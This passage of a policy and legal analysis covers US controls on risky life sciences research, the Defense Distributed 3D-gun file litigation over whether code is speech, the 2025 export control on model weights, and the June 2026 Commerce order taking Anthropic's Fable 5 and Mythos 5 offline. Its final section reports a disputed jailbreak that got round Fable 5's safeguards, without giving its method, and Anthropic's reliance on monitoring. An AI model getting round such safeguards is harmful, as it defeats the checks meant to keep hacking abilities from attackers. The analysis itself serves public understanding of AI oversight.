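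The policy affects publication less directly. A researcher's safety plan may include warning a journal before she submits a paper, and universities must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. Journals can choose whether to give sensitive papers extra review. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, says in a summary with the same title that the policy is not meant to impede publication of basic or applied research. Officials now mainly try to prevent dangerous results from being produced, so that they don't have to suppress them later.

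Funding conditions, like the one Leonard Adleman accepted for his cryptography research, also avoid much of the legal trouble with prior restraint, because a researcher who dislikes them can turn down the money. But a scientist who can't run a laboratory without federal grants has little real choice.

Much of the new system did not yet exist in early October 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency set its own requirements. The government had until 18 October to create the review panel and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance.

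### Research without federal money

A funding condition gives the government little power over a laboratory that doesn't want federal funding. According to the first footnote of the July policy, Congress would have to act before the government could stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American organisations. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

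The policy does affect some privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report potentially dangerous projects even when a company or charity pays for them. An institution without federal funding that ignores the government's advice may also find it harder to win grants or contracts later. These measures work best on organisations that want government funding.

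The 2025 executive order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, according to Mondaq. The July 2026 policy instead left the subject to a working group that would explore new rules and legislation. U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would create a federal security board for life sciences research. But the board would review proposals for federal funding, so privately funded research would still not be covered.

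The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work. A private company needs approval to keep a listed virus, but the programme doesn't give officials a general power to stop the company from publishing what it learns.

This gap matters for AI because companies can train large models with their own money. Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at biology and plans to publish the weights. If the company has no federal life sciences grant to lose, the policy gives officials no power to delay the release.

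A grant would have a limited effect because the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building software or using it to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biological projects.

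The funding rules apply again when a federally funded scientist proposes to make what a model has designed. This resembles Zhang and Henderson's suggestion that governments concentrate on the later steps toward a weapon, but the rules cover only people who ask for federal money. They don't cover someone who downloads the weights and works in a private laboratory, though the select agent rules would still apply to any listed pathogen.

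Officials could also make a request, as they did in 2011. That request delayed publication because two journals controlled the usual route to publication and chose to wait. A developer can upload weights without an editor's approval. The board first proposed publishing the flu papers without their dangerous parts, but a developer can't do this with weights.

The board wanted controlled access, but nobody could build a system for it in time. A hosted model comes closer to that kind of access, because the developer can limit the model's biology functions to approved laboratories.

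## Files for 3D-printed guns and the question of when code is speech

The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s did not settle how far the First Amendment protects a file that makes a machine do something. The question came up again in 2013 over files for printing guns. A 3D printer follows a digital model to build an object, usually from thin layers of plastic. Someone with a printer and the right file can make gun parts with far less skill than a gunsmith needs.

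Defense Distributed, a Texas company that promotes gun rights, put files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator on its website that May. A home-printed Liberator has no serial number, so the police can't trace it. According to press reports, people downloaded the files about 100,000 times in the first two days.

### The arms export rules

The State Department wrote to the company within days, relying on the arms export rules it had used against encryption software. The department said that the files might be controlled "technical data" and that the company might have released them without the required permission, according to the letter as quoted by Lawfare, a national security law website. It told the company to take the files down and request an official decision on whether the rules covered them.

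The company removed the files and made the request. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, says the State Department took nearly two years to answer and did so only after the company sued. The State Department then required a licence for most of the files. EFF objected that a publisher could not challenge such a decision in court. The Justice Department had raised a similar problem in its 1978 opinion on cryptography.

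The company asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would let it publish while the lawsuit continued. A trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. According to Justia's *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2016), the company failed to meet two requirements unrelated to whether it would eventually win, one of which was to show that the harm to it outweighed the harm to the government. The majority therefore did not decide whether the files were speech.

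Judge Davis (2016), writing for the majority, reasoned that wrongly refusing an injunction would only delay the company, whereas files posted under a wrongly granted one would stay online forever. Judge Warren had made a similar comparison in the *Progressive* case. But *The Right to Share Arms?*, a law journal commentary, points out that the Liberator files had already spread online. Davis's reasoning was stronger for designs that the company had not yet published. Judge Jones dissented because she thought the licence requirement was a prior restraint that the court should have confronted.

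The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2017, and the Supreme Court refused to take it in January 2018. A few months later, although the government had so far defended its position successfully, the State Department settled. It agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay almost $40,000 of its costs.

The company put files back online in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, where Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the State Department's change on 31 July. He found that the department had probably loosened the rules without first taking steps that Congress required, and he did not decide the free speech question.

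In 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms to the Commerce Department's export rules, the EAR. The EAR exclude published technology and software, but the department made an exception for some gun files. It still controls posting a file online if the file is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. The states challenged the move, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review it. The Commerce Department has narrowed the published-material exclusion for both gun files and encryption software.

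### New Jersey's law

Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, recounts that the state's attorney general also threatened in July 2018 to sue the company unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and spent the autumn mailing them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

That November, New Jersey made it a crime to print a gun or certain gun parts without being registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The same law makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make them. The ban on giving instructions covers free sharing over the internet as well as sales.

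The company resumed online distribution in 2020, but it now turns away everyone outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation whose members wanted the files, had sued the attorney general in federal court in Texas in 2018. The judge sent the claims to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit later held that the transfer was wrong, but it had no power to bring the claims back, and the New Jersey court refused to return them. That court dismissed the lawsuit in 2023. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, affirmed the dismissal in Krause's opinion.

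### Coverage and protection

Lawyers distinguish between what the First Amendment covers and what it protects. A newspaper report of a troopship's sailing date is covered because it is speech, but the government may still be able to stop it in wartime. The sale of a faulty car brake is not covered, so banning it raises no free speech question.

Whether the First Amendment covers a file determines how much the government must prove to restrict it. A state generally needs only a rational reason to restrict a file that isn't covered, as with an ordinary product, but it must meet a more demanding test if the file is covered. The appeals courts in earlier code cases chose intermediate scrutiny, the test Judge Richey had used in Karn's case over the encryption disk. Courts apply a stricter test to laws that target particular ideas.

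The plaintiffs argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code. Krause accepted that code can express ideas, but held that courts cannot assume it does, because all code also performs a function. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment.

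Her main reason is that an act does not become speech merely because someone could learn from it. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. Nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank. Similarly, she wrote, a law against distributing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, does not automatically violate a programmer's rights.

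The bank robbery example is weaker than it seems because the robbery is itself the harm, whereas sharing a gun file comes before anyone has made a gun. A manual on robbing banks is a closer comparison. The First Amendment plainly covers such a manual, even if a court might allow the state to punish its author in some circumstances.

Krause's comparison with navigational charts fits better. Before 1991, courts had held publishers of faulty aeronautical charts liable as if the charts were defective products. In a case that year about a book on wild mushrooms, the Ninth Circuit compared such charts to a compass, a tool that a pilot relies on, whereas it considered the book to be thought and expression. If a chart can convey plenty of information and still count as a tool, calling a gun file "information" does not settle whether the First Amendment covers it.

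The plaintiffs cited two Supreme Court cases for the broader view that sharing information is always speech. One concerned sales of data on doctors' prescriptions, and the other concerned a secretly recorded telephone call about teachers' pay talks. Krause answered that the Court had struck down the prescription-data law because it discriminated against certain viewpoints, and that the recorded call was itself a conversation on a public issue.

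She then listed what a court should examine:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how the person who writes or uses the code interacts with it
- who is communicating through the code, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether the code serves to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what the code communicates, if anything

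Krause did not say how much weight each consideration carries. Under this approach, the same file could be covered in one setting and not in another. For example, an engineering lecturer who sends students a model of a pistol part so that they can discuss its weak points has a good argument that the file communicates ideas. A company that sends the identical file to a customer who loads it straight into a printer has a much weaker argument. Krause did not explain how a court should treat a public website, which serves both kinds of user.

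### What the plaintiffs failed to show

The company used "digital firearms information" to mean everything it wanted to publish, including plain text about federal gun laws and two kinds of design file. Computer-aided design (CAD) files let people build and alter a model of an object on a screen but are not ready for a printer, while computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files are. The plaintiffs listed many file formats without saying which were CAD or CAM files.

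Krause found two faults in this. The plaintiffs had not identified which files the New Jersey law prohibited, and it clearly did not prohibit all of them, since some, such as an essay on gun laws, cannot be used to program a printer. They also gave no facts from which the court could tell whether the prohibited files expressed anything. They said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which she treated as a conclusion rather than a fact.

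A better complaint would probably have addressed each type of file separately. It could have described what a designer sees on opening the file, whether designers use it to criticise and improve one another's work, and what a person still has to do before a printer can make the part.

On the last point, the plaintiffs did say that neither kind of design file runs by itself and that both are "mere information stores". If so, the files resemble blueprints, which are usually covered as speech. Krause quoted this passage but did not explain why it was not enough. She acknowledged that CAD and CAM files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, and said the complaint contained too little about them for her to go further.

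The plaintiffs were partly responsible for this outcome. The trial judge had told them what information was missing from their complaint and offered them a chance to add it, but they chose not to. They lost without a ruling on whether the First Amendment covers the Liberator files.

The Third Circuit also did not decide whether New Jersey's law would survive if the First Amendment covered the files, or whether the law is a prior restraint, targets particular content or restricts too much speech. But it rejected a claim that the words "may be used" made the law too vague. Krause wrote that whether a given file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, and that juries answer such technical questions every day. She dismissed the plaintiffs' claim to a constitutional right to make guns because they had not said that the law stopped any of them from printing one.

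Both sides described the ruling in ways that suited them. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to legal technicalities. That understates the ruling, because the rule that a publisher must first prove that its code is expressive now binds federal trial courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a gun control group that had filed a brief for New Jersey, overstates the ruling. The court did not find the law constitutional, because it never reached the question of whether the law was justified.

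### The other appeals courts

Krause wrote that the Third Circuit was joining three other appeals courts in holding that the First Amendment can cover code. Her rule differs most from that of the Sixth Circuit, which held in Junger's case over encryption programs that source code is protected because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. Krause thought the Sixth Circuit gave too much weight to what code might express and too little to how people actually use it. She also rejected its comparison of code to a musical score, writing that playing music is always expressive while some code only gets a task done.

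The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion in Bernstein's case is closer to hers, because it relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to test and review ideas.

The Second Circuit's position lies between the two. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a man who had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The court distinguished three audiences for code. A programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. Communication with an ordinary user through a program may or may not be. Code that conveys information to another programmer, including object code, is covered by the First Amendment.

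Corley still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on distributing such programs because it was aimed at their ability to unlock DVDs, not at the information they conveyed to readers. A publisher can therefore establish that the First Amendment covers a file and still have to take it down.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The full Third Circuit declined to rehear the case in April 2026, and on 10 August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit first accepts that the First Amendment covers the code, then considers its function when deciding whether the government has justified the restriction. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so a publisher can lose before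 the government has to justify anything.

They also warn that the Third Circuit's rule requires something close to an expert report in the complaint, before either side has gathered evidence. A small publisher might find that hard to provide. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's decision, a federal judge in Florida adopted its list of considerations in another case and refused temporary relief because the plaintiffs had not supplied enough facts.

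The two courts disagree, but less than the petition suggests. Junger wrote his programs to show students how computers work, so he would probably have passed Krause's test too. The courts would reach different results mainly over source code that someone distributes only for what it does. The Sixth Circuit's ruling also concerned source code, and a court would have to extend it to cover printer files. Blackman and Flores avoid this problem by asking about "communicative computer code", a phrase that assumes the files communicate.

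They also cite a 2022 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that writing code is protected speech and that every other appeals court to consider the issue agreed. The decision is weaker support than it looks, because the government had conceded that the First Amendment covered the code.

The petition raises a second issue, whether New Jersey's federal court should have returned the case to Texas. The Supreme Court could take the case because of that issue alone. If the plaintiffs won on it, the Court might set aside the Third Circuit's decision without ruling on whether code is speech.

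New Jersey at first told the Supreme Court it would not respond to the petition. According to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Court asked for a response anyway on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. Such a request usually means that at least one justice wants a closer look, though the Court still turns down most of these petitions. By early December it had not said whether it would hear the case. A refusal would leave the Third Circuit's rule in force in that circuit without endorsing it.

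### Files already online

Because of legal action, Defense Distributed twice took its files down and still screens visitors. But people who had already downloaded the files could post them elsewhere, including on foreign websites that American officials could not easily reach. Blackman and Flores write that "millions of downloads" followed the company's releases. That figure comes from the company itself and covers all its files, and it doesn't show how many people downloaded them or printed a gun.

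A restriction can still slow the spread of new or improved designs and make old ones harder for casual users to find. To do more, officials have to pursue one distributor after another, often far away. *Third Circuit Code Is Speech Just Not for Guns* (2026), from the gun rights outlet Bearing Arms, reports that California has pursued several people who host such files and live thousands of miles from the state. Officials who pursue distant distributors can also face lawsuits in other states. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit held that New Jersey's attorney general could be sued in Texas because he had aimed his threats at a publisher there.

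New Jersey's ban on unlicensed printing applies even if the state can't find the distributor. If a resident downloads an old copy of the Liberator from a foreign website, the state may have nobody it can prosecute for sharing the file, but printing the pistol is still a crime.

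## The 2025 export rule on AI model weights

By 2023 the Commerce Department had narrowed its exclusion for published material twice, for encryption software and for some gun files. That October, in his executive order on AI, President Biden asked the department for a report on powerful general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce office that advises the president on communications and internet policy, wrote the report.

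NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024 and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that July. According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA weighed the benefits of open weights, such as innovation and reproducible research, against the risks of misuse. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do, rather than the dangers of AI in general.

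Releasing the weights of a model that can write convincing scam emails adds little risk if hosted models already write equally good ones for anyone who asks. It adds more if hosted models refuse and users can strip the refusals from the downloaded model. NTIA similarly compared remedies, weighing rules aimed at open models against broader measures. For example, a bank that checks unusual payments can stop some scams regardless of which model wrote the email.

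The result of such an analysis depends heavily on the baseline. If officials compare each open model only with the one released before it, each increase may look small even though the total is large.

NTIA (2024) recommended that the government actively monitor the risks but not restrict the open weights of models available in mid-2024. It did not rule out later restrictions.

### The control on unpublished weights

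Less than six months later, in the last week of Biden's presidency, BIS issued the first general American export control on model weights. It applied only to unpublished weights. The control was a small part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with advanced chips.

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of items that may need an export licence. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the "parameters" of any model trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, and defined parameters as any values learned during training. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

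It takes a large company or a government to reach that threshold. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, the calculation is:

10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds on one chip, or about 7,900 years

A developer with 30,000 such chips would need a little more than three months.

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Other developers can often find a model's architecture in published papers or work it out, but they can't produce equivalent weights without thousands of advanced chips. BIS set the threshold high enough to exclude smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

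The rule used computing power to estimate a model's ability, because models trained with more of it generally perform better. Developers set a computing budget before training starts, so a company could tell in advance whether it would need a licence. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. BIS warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help people without expertise make weapons, and a small specialised model of that kind could fall far below the threshold.

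The rule required a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but it exempted many transfers to companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive the weights in most of the world if they took specified security measures, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Outside the favoured places, BIS would normally refuse a licence to anyone who needed one.

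For example, a French company could have stored an American developer's weights in a data centre in Brazil. A Brazilian company storing the same weights in the same building would have needed a licence, and BIS would have presumed it should refuse. BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that weights are easy to copy. If a terrorist group obtained them even once, it might have permanent access to everything the model could do.

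The control also covered weights produced abroad with advanced chips subject to American export rules. A laboratory in the United Arab Emirates that trained a large enough model on such chips would have needed American permission to send the unpublished weights to a partner in India.

The rule did not restrict all foreign access. An Indian engineer employed by a Californian company could work with the weights in California without a deemed-export licence, and the rule put no new restrictions on a customer in Brazil using a hosted model over the internet. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting foreigners use the models.

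### Why BIS left published weights out

A note to entry 4E091 excluded any model with parameters "published" under section 734.7 of the EAR. The developer of a controlled model therefore needed a licence to email the weights to one company in Brazil, but not to post them on a website where anyone could download them.

BIS defended the exclusion mainly by comparing open and closed models. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, partly because they had been trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better methods, which they kept secret.

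BIS also thought that, "for now", the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use the weights to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products, such as translation software, that needed expertise the large AI developers lacked. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers themselves.

These reasons fit poorly with those for controlling closed weights. BIS had worried that people who obtained the weights could remove a model's safeguards and spread copies around the world. Publishing the weights lets anyone do this, while a licensed transfer to one company creates only a risk of that outcome. The exclusion therefore made sense only while open models were much weaker than closed ones, but the rule set no upper limit, so a developer could have published a model trained with ten times the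 threshold amount of compute without a licence. BIS said the government would keep monitoring the risks, but acting on them would have required changing the rule.

A second note excluded from the control any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on a range of widely used benchmarks. Developers could use government guidance to decide for themselves whether their models qualified, or ask BIS for a ruling. The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models, would assess the best published models.

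If a company published a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would need no licence, even if they were above the original threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free.

This provision kept BIS from restricting models that had open equivalents, but it also let outsiders loosen the control. The text did not require the published model to be American, so a Chinese company could have freed American closed models from the licence requirement by publishing a strong model of its own. The comparison also relied on overall benchmark scores. A closed model with a lower overall score than an open one might still be much better at designing viruses, and someone who wanted that ability would have good reason to steal the closed model.

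BIS also let companies train open models further and keep the results outside the control. The added training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the figure for matching the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, three-quarters of the usual threshold for a new model. BIS called this a relatively small amount of extra training, but it could have produced a substantially more capable model that the company would not have had to publish.

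### What counts as published

The exclusion in section 734.7 is much older than the Diffusion Rule and applies to technology and software in general. Unclassified material counts as published once someone makes it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. The section's examples include libraries, open conferences, and subscriptions and websites open to anyone. A publisher can charge for access as long as anyone can buy it.

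Most open-weight releases easily fit this description. Weights that anyone can download and pass on are published, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. It is less clear whether weights are published if the developer approves each applicant or forbids recipients to share the file, because both conditions limit who can get it. A licence that only bans certain uses, such as military ones, raises less doubt, since people can still pass the weights on.

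Under Section 734.7, a company, a university or a single programmer can publish without asking BIS, in the United States or abroad. The section does not expressly exclude material posted without the owner's consent. If a thief put a company's secret weights online, the thief could face prosecution under other laws and perhaps for an unlicensed export, but people who later downloaded the file could argue that it was already published.

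BIS evidently read the exclusion as covering the first upload of weights, since the Diffusion Rule's explanation refers to letting developers publish them "without a license". The exclusion would be of little use if that upload needed a licence. The section also covers manuscripts that researchers send to editors and reviewers intending to publish them. Under these rules, Ron Fouchier could much more easily have answered the claim that he needed an export licence to send his bird flu paper to a journal.

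This protection comes mainly from a regulation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, contains no general exemption for published technology. Congress did bar Commerce from using the Act's emerging-technology provisions to control informational materials, such as books and films, that an older sanctions law protects. It is unclear whether weights would count as such materials, and BIS based the Diffusion Rule mainly on the Act's general licensing powers rather than on the emerging-technology provisions.

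BIS could therefore amend section 734.7 to keep some published weights under control, as it already does for certain encryption software and gun files. BIS notes that ECRA lets it issue such rules without first asking for public comment, so it could act quickly. A new exception might require a licence to post the weights of any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. A developer could still challenge the exception under the First Amendment, as Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption rules, although weights are harder to defend as speech than his source code was.

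### How the rule ended

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Shortly before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised to rescind the rule in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later. American companies and allied governments had protested about the rule's effects.

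BIS left entry 4E091 in the regulations for eighteen months after this announcement, which some accounts treat as the rescission. During that time, the regulations still required developers to get a licence before sending controlled weights abroad, but the government had said it would not enforce the requirement.

BIS rescinded the rule through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS released the text on 15 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that it was published and took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says that the new rule formalised the rescission announced in May 2025. 4E091 therefore formally ended on 19 November 2026, although the government had already abandoned it.

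According to the National Law Review (2026), the new rule removed entry 4E091, along with the provision on foreign-made weights and the licence exemption for companies in favoured places. It kept some of the Diffusion Rule's provisions on chips. Neither the National Law Review nor Morrison Foerster lists any new control on weights, and BIS's announcement (2026) covers only access to chips and servers, so no general control on weights appears to have replaced 4E091.

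BIS turned instead to the computing power that developers need to produce weights. Chinese companies that can't import advanced American chips may be able to rent them in data centres abroad. Under the 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such access must also apply for a licence to continue.

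This approach has a practical advantage over controlling weights, because chips, unlike weights, cannot be downloaded. Its legal basis is less certain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA gives BIS all the authority it now claims, and notes that Congress never passed a bill BIS had supported to extend its powers over remote access.

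The chip rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to train a new model, but it does not stop that company from downloading an American model whose weights are already public. Running a downloaded model also takes far less computing power than training one.

The government dropped enforcement of the Diffusion Rule's weights control just before companies had to comply, so the eighteen months it stayed in the regulations offer little evidence of whether it would have prevented leaks. Although the control has been removed, the EAR can still require a licence to send unpublished American weights to an embargoed country or for a prohibited military use. Officials can also impose requirements on individual companies, as they did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

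## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer. Within hours, its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable in the world, were offline for everyone. Both were hosted models, so customers never held the weights.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and about a week later it said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. According to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found flaws in every operating system and every web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 20 organisations that run important infrastructure, and later to about 150, to help them secure their software.

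### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

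The order also states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for releasing AI models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded the same day that the government had no veto and that developers would still decide when to release their models.

The disclaimer covers only the section on the voluntary framework, and a later section preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce already had its export powers, so its letter ten days later was consistent with the text of the order, though hard to reconcile with the order's voluntary approach.

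Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, including about 150 new ones in 15 countries. Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, went to the public. If a request to Fable 5 looked dangerous, an older model answered it or it went unanswered. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to Anthropic said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

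At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a stated export, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in California. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, a customer later alleged in a lawsuit that the company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties.

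The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it didn't know which of its customers were foreign. It left its older models running. For an individual, the rule depended on citizenship or permanent residence, not location, so blocking internet addresses outside the United States would still have let through a German student in Boston. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

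The shutdown also cut off users the government had no evident reason to fear. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while testing them for dangers. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley researcher, suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. That is possible, since American customers lost a product they were entitled to use, but nobody has shown that Anthropic could have separated them from other users that evening.

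### Two accounts of the bypass

The government acted after another company reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that CNN learned the company was Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. He said that Anthropic refused and that the government reluctantly turned to export controls. He considered the jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might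 use the models.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order. It said the bypass exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without one.

Anthropic distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The American and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 and found none. The company conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It relied on monitoring to catch and stop attackers when safeguards failed.

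The two sides disagreed about the facts, but they also seem to have used different tests. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts an incremental-risk test with a capability-based one. Anthropic used the incremental-risk test, much as NTIA had for open weights in 2024. Under that test, if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, keeping Fable 5 from a hostile government denies it little. Under a capability-based test, a dangerous ability justifies action whatever other models can do.

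Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability-based test, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off at any time. But switching it off does not undo an attack already carried out with it or erase what an attacker has learned.

Outsiders can't easily tell which account is closer to the truth. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of such models. When members asked whether BIS itself had done the analysis, he pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department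 (S&P Global, 2026).

Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. If the report is true, it would fit the letter's legal basis better than the jailbreak does.

Some observers suspected that the government's real motive was to target Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. But two weeks after the order, it asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not its only target.

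### How the controls ended

Anthropic negotiated rather than sued. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was no longer needed to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

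Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* pointed out that his letter did not mention Fable 5. For four days, selected organisations could use the stronger model while the version with more safeguards stayed offline. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. They could check a list of organisations that run infrastructure, but Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

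Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his account of what the company had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
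- tell the government about any malicious activity

The second undertaking goes further than the original order. The June letter named two models, so a successor would not have needed a licence, as the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) observes. The settlement gave the government a say over models that did not yet exist. The extent of that say is unclear, because a promise to "work diligently" on releases could mean anything from a telephone call to waiting for approval.

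### The two legal grounds

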